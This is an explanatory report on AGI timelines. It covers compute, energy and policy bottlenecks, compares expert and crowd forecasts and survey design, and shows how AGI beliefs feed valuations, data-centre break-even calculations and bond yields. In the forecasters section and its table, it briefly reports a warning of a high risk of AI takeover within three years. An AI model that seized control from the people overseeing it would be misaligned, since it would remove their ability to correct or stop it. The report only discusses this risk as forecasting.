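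Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether computing power and research labor can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They can in one version of the model, but not in the version that accounts for how large the leading models had become. Four companies provide too little data to show which version is right, and the data end before coding agents were widely used.

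Better judgment could reduce the need for experiments. In a comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Even so, AI may run out of easy improvements. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its use of the chip can at most double. And if training consists of two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

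Tom's Hardware describes an internal test at Anthropic that may show one of these spurts. Each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The improvement is impressive, but a piece of code has a maximum speed, and the result is weak evidence of whether AI can invent a better way of training.

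### Chips, electricity and data

The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Slower growth would leave less computing power for training and experiments, and it could also make better algorithms less useful. They cite a study that found algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements apparently help only at large scale, so if training runs stopped growing, AI researchers might keep finding better algorithms without producing much better models.

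Electricity is likely to become a tighter limit towards 2030. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly twice the 485 they used in 2025. It attributed about three-quarters of the increase to AI, and said slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were limiting growth.

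These figures are hard to reconcile with the growth in chips. Five more years at 3.3-fold a year would increase computing capacity nearly 400-fold. Suppose AI used only 50 of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Under the agency's projection, AI's electricity use could then grow about ninefold, and chips would have to become about 45 times as efficient to make up the difference. Either the projection is too low or the growth in computing power will slow before 2030. The conflict matters less for 2027, because two years of growth at that rate would increase capacity only about 11-fold.

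Local opposition adds to the delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years.

Researchers agree less about data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers can remove poor text from a training set only once, but they can keep creating practice problems for reinforcement learning, and AI can help. This practice works best for tasks with checkable answers, so a shortage of good data hinders AI that can manage people or treat patients more than AI that writes better training code.

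METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power, experiments or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If the finding is right, these limits are unlikely to prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but it does not cover the rest of the period to 2030.

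### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments could also choose to slow down. In June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said that it would slow or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same, because otherwise a pause would only change which company leads. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

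The call had no obvious immediate effect, since METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for October. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to its rivals, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether rivals that promised to slow down had done so. Anthropic has since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could make such promises easier to check.

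In November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If four such models separate today's AI from a superhuman AI researcher, the waits would add eight to twelve months. A forecast of 2027 would then move to 2028, still before 2030.

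Congress could impose a longer delay. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, one draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after nearly all of the AI Futures Project's dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

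## What forecasters predict and how the definition moves the date

As of late 2026, published forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to several decades away. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it arises because forecasters are predicting different events. Below, "AGI" means whatever each forecaster defined it to mean.

### Forecasts up to late 2026

Google DeepMind's leaders define AGI in two ways. Shane Legg's minimal AGI has to do only what a typical person can do. In September he said it was premature to declare AGI achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*), and on 25 November he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg. Demis Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October he expected AGI in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029,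 whereas earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala. The two forecasts are compatible, since a system could match a typical person and still lack the scientific creativity that Hassabis requires.

People who study AI risk often date events other than AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "timelines" can refer to a capability, an effect on the physical world, or the moment after which people can no longer change the outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas Lifland and colleagues all think it likely. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a November lecture that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He expects much faster progress within a year or two but gave no date for AGI. His warning still implies at least as high a chance that AI will be capable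 of a takeover within those three years.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He has since updated his views in response to METR's report on Anthropic, so that estimate is probably outdated.

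Among the sceptics, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy put AGI about a decade away, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions that Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Yann LeCun gives no date, but he denies that language models can reach AGI.

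The forecasting platform Metaculus combines the predictions of about 1,800 people on "weakly general AI" and about 1,900 on "general AI". According to Longterm Wiki, the harder "general AI" question requires a system to pass a Turing test, show robotic capabilities and do well on two benchmarks. A system that did most office work but could not handle objects would fail it. Metaculus forecasters also expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general AI". Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely much on the exact months.

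The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this is the only one of the report's nine predictions without a definition. The missing definition matters because Benaich grades his predictions a year later. Of the previous ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a panel of AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records, gives a much later date. It defines AGI as AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

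| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
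| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July–October 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | July–October 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
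| Scott Alexander | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade |
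| Ege Erdil | 2025 | AGI | Several decades |

### Why similar questions gave 2047 and 2116

The most cited survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

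An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to a requirement for economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider "feasibility, not adoption", so this can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored the instruction.

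Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they describe differences in how they asked the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

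How the answers are combined can widen such a gap. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If 40% of respondents see almost no chance of full automation this century, the averaged probability can reach 50% only when the other 60% of respondents are, on average, about 83% confident that it has happened. If the questions about surgeons and salespeople pushed a minority towards very late dates, the combined date could move by decades. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement.

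Even the form of a single question had a large effect on the forecasts. Respondents who were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave answers that put it 17 years away, in 2040. Those who were asked for the chance of this happening within fixed numbers of years gave answers that put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057. The difference is several times longer than the period from 2027 to 2030.

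Wording can have far larger effects when people estimate small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered as "1 in X" and were given examples of other rare events.

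### Newer surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. Later surveys asked about a harder milestone, machines that can do every task. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives their 50% dates as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the last two still fall within the earlier range. The latest survey's date for all occupations was 2098, which narrowed the gap between all tasks and all occupations to 56 years.

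AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of that latest round. The project did not publish them until September 2026, and the answers predate nearly all of the progress with agents. About 10% of the invited researchers responded. Portfolio adds that staff at leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey drew its names from.

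A smaller survey from October 2026 gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside their original training. 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% dated AGI to late 2031 or earlier. But 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expect AGI soon must also expect the breakthrough soon.

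The contrast with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date comes partly from the definitions. Matching a well-trained person across a wide range of tasks is much easier than beating the top tenth of professionals in every office occupation. The surveys also had different respondents, and GPT-6 Astra was released between them. With only 103 respondents, the Cybernews percentages could be off by up to about 10 points either way by chance.

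### Moving from one milestone to another

Conditional probabilities make forecasts of different milestones comparable. Take Legg's 65% for minimal AGI before 2028. Suppose that AI has a 40% chance of replacing most remote workers by 2030 if minimal AGI arrives on that schedule, and a 10% chance otherwise. These last two figures are illustrative, not anyone's forecast. Then

chance of replacement by 2030 = 0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.295

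A forecaster can thus think minimal AGI is more likely than not before 2028 and still see less than a one-in-three chance that AI will replace most remote workers by 2030. That chance depends mainly on the 40% figure. It would be 16.5% if the figure were 20%, and 49% if the figure were 70%.

AI that can automate all white-collar work would also count as minimal AGI, so the two forecasts can be combined. Legg gives minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and the middle of the AI Futures Project's range gives the stronger system a 50% chance. Anyone who accepts both figures must also accept that, if minimal AGI arrives before 2028, the stronger system has a 0.50 / 0.65, or 77%, chance of arriving before 2028 too. At the top of the project's range, 65%, that chance rises to 100%. Accepting both forecasts therefore means expecting very fast progress from an ordinary person's abilities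 to those of the best experts, even though the forecasts look similar in the table.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039, but both figures assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

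Alexander separates what AI can do from what employers use it for. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing at least half of knowledge-work jobs less than three years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. He also gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, so the chance of both is about 6% if the speed of adoption doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

A conditional probability does not measure cause and effect, a distinction that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also draws. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027, chips were probably plentiful and governments probably did not slow development much. Both conditions would also help AI replace workers. So a government that delayed minimal AGI would not necessarily reduce the chance of replacement from 40% to 10%.

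### Which forecasts came true

Many early predictions of human-level AI failed. I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Marvin Minsky predicted a machine of general human ability by 1978, but neither arrived on time. The researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 were also far too optimistic. The proposal for the meeting promised "a significant advance" in one summer, though ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) overstates their ambition when it says they expected to solve machine intelligence in that time.

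Some recent predictions expected AI to advance faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached a verdict on five prominent forecasts by September and counted only one as correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site selects the most publicized predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often forecasters are right.

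Forecasts of measured capabilities, by contrast, have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on hard problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Todd (2026), who served on the panel and had predicted 23%, reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score reached 53% before the end of 2025. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

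The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations came in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted this progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

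Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress, experts somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Events that the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. His comparison covers only 18 months and relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP so far. Recent experience is therefore a good reason to expect AGI earlier if the definition relies on tests, but a weaker reason if the definition relies on AI replacing workers.

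Accuracy about the next year doesn't show who is right about AGI either. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups had predicted the benchmark results of 2025 about equally well. The groups disagree mainly about what high scores imply, and the 2025 results could not test that.

The most detailed forecasts have also shifted by years within months, so their dates deserve wide margins of error. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved its forecast for the full automation of coding three to five years later. By the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly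 earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

Crowd forecasts have also shifted. Metaculus once predicted human-like AI by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Its median for the harder "general AI" question was 2033 in early 2026 and 2030 by the autumn.

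### Incentives and selection

Company leaders have reasons to predict early dates, since such predictions can attract investors and staff. Academics and superforecasters have less money at stake, but Todd's comparison suggests that this did not make them more accurate. Metaculus scores its users on accuracy, but a score they won't receive until 2030 gives them little incentive to be accurate today.

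Selection is harder to correct for. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Anthropic's employees may know more, since they use unreleased models and much of their work is programming, where AI is strongest. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and those who stop expecting it may leave. The survey can't separate these explanations. Surveys of published researchers would be biased toward slower progress if they miss the people who see the newest systems.

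Forecasters outside the AI companies are not fully independent of the companies or of one another. Mother Jones describes the people who issue the most urgent warnings as a small world. METR takes no money from AI labs, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees. The forecasters also share much of their evidence. When several of them move their forecasts to 2027 after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in the pace of its own models' progress.

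## From AGI forecasts to investment forecasts

Anyone who pays for a data centre or buys shares in an AI company is relying on a forecast about AI. The forecast has to cover returns as well as timing, because AGI could arrive on time and still earn its backers too little. Here "AGI" means AI that can do most paid cognitive work, unless a source defines it differently.

### Spending, revenue and losses

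*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips, in the third quarter of 2026. This capital expenditure was 84% higher than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after this spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year before.

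Shareholders have become harder to please. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% in a day even though Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter. The shares fell partly because growth in search advertising slowed. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its cloud business, Azure, grew 48%.

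The companies that develop the leading models are growing quickly, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made an operating profit in the third quarter.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.6 billion |

Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* takes OpenAI's figures from documents the company gave investors. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the gap between their revenues is uncertain. It puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of September, but mentions another report's figure of $70 billion.

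Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market debut. The shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At the closing price, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion on its existing shares, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. The $2 trillion in The Korea Times' headline, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), matches the company's value at the opening price with those extra shares included.

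Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it can afford the first year's payments. It will need much higher revenue or more money from investors and lenders to pay for the rest.

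### How a belief about AGI enters a valuation

An investor can turn a belief about AGI into a price in four steps:

1. List the possible scenarios, such as AGI, steady progress and a stall, and give each a probability.
2. Estimate the total yearly profit that AI would make possible in each scenario.
3. Estimate what share of that profit would go to the owner of this particular asset.
4. Discount later profits, because a dollar in five years is worth less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 due in five years is worth about $62 now.

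In symbols,

value = Σ P(s) × Σ (profit × share) / (1 + r)^t

The first sum runs over the scenarios s and the second over the years t. P(s) is the probability of scenario s, and r is the discount rate.

Forecasts of AGI help only with the first step. The third step is easy to overlook. If several companies sell equally good AI workers, competition will push prices down and most of the benefit will go to customers. OpenAI has already cut the prices of its latest models to win business from Anthropic, according to Jin. Shareholders' returns also depend on who controls the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Someone who expects Anthropic to build AGI must still judge how much of the profit ordinary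 shareholders would receive.

The same calculation can start with a price and find the profits that would justify it. At a 10% discount rate, a value of $1.8 trillion requires profits of $180 billion a year forever, more than two and a half times Anthropic's current annualised revenue. If profits grew by 5% a year forever, $90 billion in the first year would be enough. Buyers at the closing price were therefore counting on very large growth, though not necessarily on AGI.

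Valuations can fall even as AGI seems to get closer. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% on 5 November. METR published its report on Anthropic's faster progress the same day, and within a week the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The buyers seem to have been reacting to the company's finances and the market rather than to this technical progress.

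### A break-even example

Suppose a group of companies spends $1 trillion on data centres that last five years and then have no value. The yearly profit that repays the cost with a return of r over n years is

profit needed = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

With r at 10% and n at 5, this comes to about $264 billion a year. Profit here means revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before subtracting the cost of the data centres.

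Now suppose that the data centres would earn $800 billion a year with AGI, $300 billion with steady progress and $100 billion if progress stalled. These figures are invented. If steady progress and a stall are equally likely, the average profit without AGI is $200 billion. With p as the probability of AGI, the investment breaks even when

800p + 200(1 − p) = 264

which gives a p of about 11%. An investor could thus think AGI very unlikely and still build the data centres. The result is sensitive to the other assumptions, however.

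| Change to the example | Probability of AGI needed to break even |
|---|---|
| No change | 11% |
| The data centres last six years | 5% |
| The discount rate is 15% | 16% |
| The AGI profits begin only in the fourth year | 31% |
| Competition halves the profit with AGI to $400 billion | 32% |
| "AGI" brings in only the $300 billion of steady progress | 64% |

Fitzgerald notes that Google told investors its servers generally have useful lives of six years and its data centres seven to 40 years. Five years is therefore a cautious assumption, unless better chips make the old ones unprofitable sooner.

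The fourth row shows why the date matters. Data centres that open at the start of 2027 will earn money until the end of 2031. If AGI starts to pay in 2030, they earn the $200 billion average until then and benefit from AGI for only two years. If it starts to pay in 2032, they don't benefit at all. Being sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 therefore doesn't give their owner a reason to expect a profit, because AGI may not start to pay until after 2031.

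Even if AGI is impossible, the investment in this example still pays off as long as the chance of a stall is below 18%. An investor may therefore learn more from evidence about whether progress will stall than from debate about when AGI will arrive.

The last row changes only the definition of AGI. Suppose an investor reads that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving immediately and uses that figure in the original example. The expected profit is $440 billion a year, and the data centres seem to be worth $668 billion more than they cost. But if the forecaster meant a score on a test, and a system with that score earns no more than steady progress would, the expected profit is only $240 billion a year. The investment then loses about $90 billion, even if the 40% forecast was accurate.

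The gap between benchmark scores and paid work can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index show. Investors need to forecast how much paid work AI will do, at what price and with how much checking, not just when someone will announce AGI.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft once stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI, so the label itself had financial value. To use invented figures, if the licence was worth $20 billion a year to Microsoft from 2027 to 2032, its present value at a 10% discount rate would be about $87 billion. A 50% chance that the board would declare AGI at the end of 2028 would have reduced that by $26 billion, even with no change in the technology. OpenAI would have made the decision, and it stood to gain from declaring AGI.

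Each revision of the contract dealt with part of this problem. Accountants could check the 2023 trigger, reportedly $100 billion in profits, but it was very different from what engineers mean by AGI. OpenAI was still making heavy losses when Brockman announced the AGI era. The expert panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but the experts would still have needed a definition of AGI.

Because the companies adopted fixed dates in April 2026, the terms will stay the same even if AI becomes far more valuable than either expected. They evidently preferred this drawback to a clause whose meaning they might have to dispute.

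### Interest rates as a forecast of AGI

Share prices combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about competition, management and much else. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at interest rates instead. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have no reason to save. Either belief reduces the supply of savings, which pushes up the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. The standard formula is

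r = ρ + σ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they want to keep their consumption steady over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extra 5% chance of extinction each year would raise ρ, and so the real rate, by about 5 percentage points.

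At the end of 2022, the real rate on both 10-year and 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades. If investors were badly wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) give reasonably good evidence that growth and interest rates are linked. They found that higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and they found a similar link in survey data from 89 countries. But none of these countries was growing at close to 30% a year, so applying the relationship to growth that fast means extrapolating far beyond the data. Evidence on how the risk of extinction affects saving is necessarily indirect. In Malawi, for example, people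 saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

The argument applies more to AGI's most extreme consequences than to AGI itself. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as technology that either raises world growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. AI could do most office work yet raise growth by only a few percentage points, because physical work, regulation and construction would still limit the economy. Low interest rates would be consistent with AGI of that kind.

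A small chance of explosive growth also raises interest rates only slightly. Suppose growth stays at 2% for five years and then has a 10% chance of jumping to 30%. With σ at 1, the 10-year real rate rises by only about 0.8 percentage points. A bond's price is an average over both outcomes, so it falls by less than 10% even if a payment is worth almost nothing to people in the high-growth outcome. Rates of 1.6% were therefore strong evidence that investors did not think explosive growth was likely, but weaker evidence that they had ruled it out.

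Another objection is that investors who expect AGI gain little by betting on it. By the time the bet pays off, they would be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter, so they might prefer to spend more now. It would take many such people to change the interest rate.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the type of growth. If growth only gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar soon means little to them. If it brings new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, they may want to save to afford them. Fast growth could then coexist with low interest rates.

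### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked directly for the effect of AI news on US government bond yields. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. In their July 2026 revision, they measured how yields changed in the weeks around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

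Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. When they looked at 15 trading days on either side of each release and adjusted for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was about 4%. With 30 days on either side, it was 13%.

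They then split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for "general AI" had moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Around the other 13, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

Chow and colleagues would predict the opposite. In the simplest economic model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome, good or bad, has become less likely. In that model, the average release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases, which is hard to believe as a response to good news about AI. The 2025 version of the study emphasised this model in its summary, but the revision gives much more space to other explanations.

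One of them is that AI may make some people rich and others poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own shares, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to have less and so save more. Chow and colleagues answered an earlier form of this objection by arguing that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, but in Maresca's model the effect on interest rates depends on who buys the bonds.

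Another possible solution to the puzzle is that faster growth would make US government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If so, the cost of insurance against a US default should fall when a strong model comes out. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this. Share prices were no clearer, as the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved around model releases as they did around randomly chosen dates.

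The result also depends on which releases count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. Because open and closed models use similar technology, the opposite changes in yields suggest that investors were reacting to who would profit from AI, or that other news coincided with the releases, neither of which gives forecasters a date for AGI.

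### Why real interest rates rose in 2026

Real interest rates are now much higher than when Chow and colleagues first wrote. At an auction on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, 10-year inflation-protected US bonds sold at a real yield of 2.903%. That was the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002, according to the German article *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026). If belief in explosive growth caused the whole rise of 1.3 percentage points since the end of 2022, the rise would correspond to about a 16% chance that growth jumps to 30% in five years' time.

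Most of the rise probably has other causes. Real yields climbed by a quarter of a percentage point between 9 and 13 November, soon after METR's report, but *US-Anleihen* (2026) attributes this to expected Federal Reserve rate increases. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) reports that two-year yields had risen by 1.17 percentage points during the year and 30-year yields by only 0.49. Expectations of explosive growth from 2030 onwards should raise long-term rates more than two-year rates, so this pattern is evidence that they are not the main cause.

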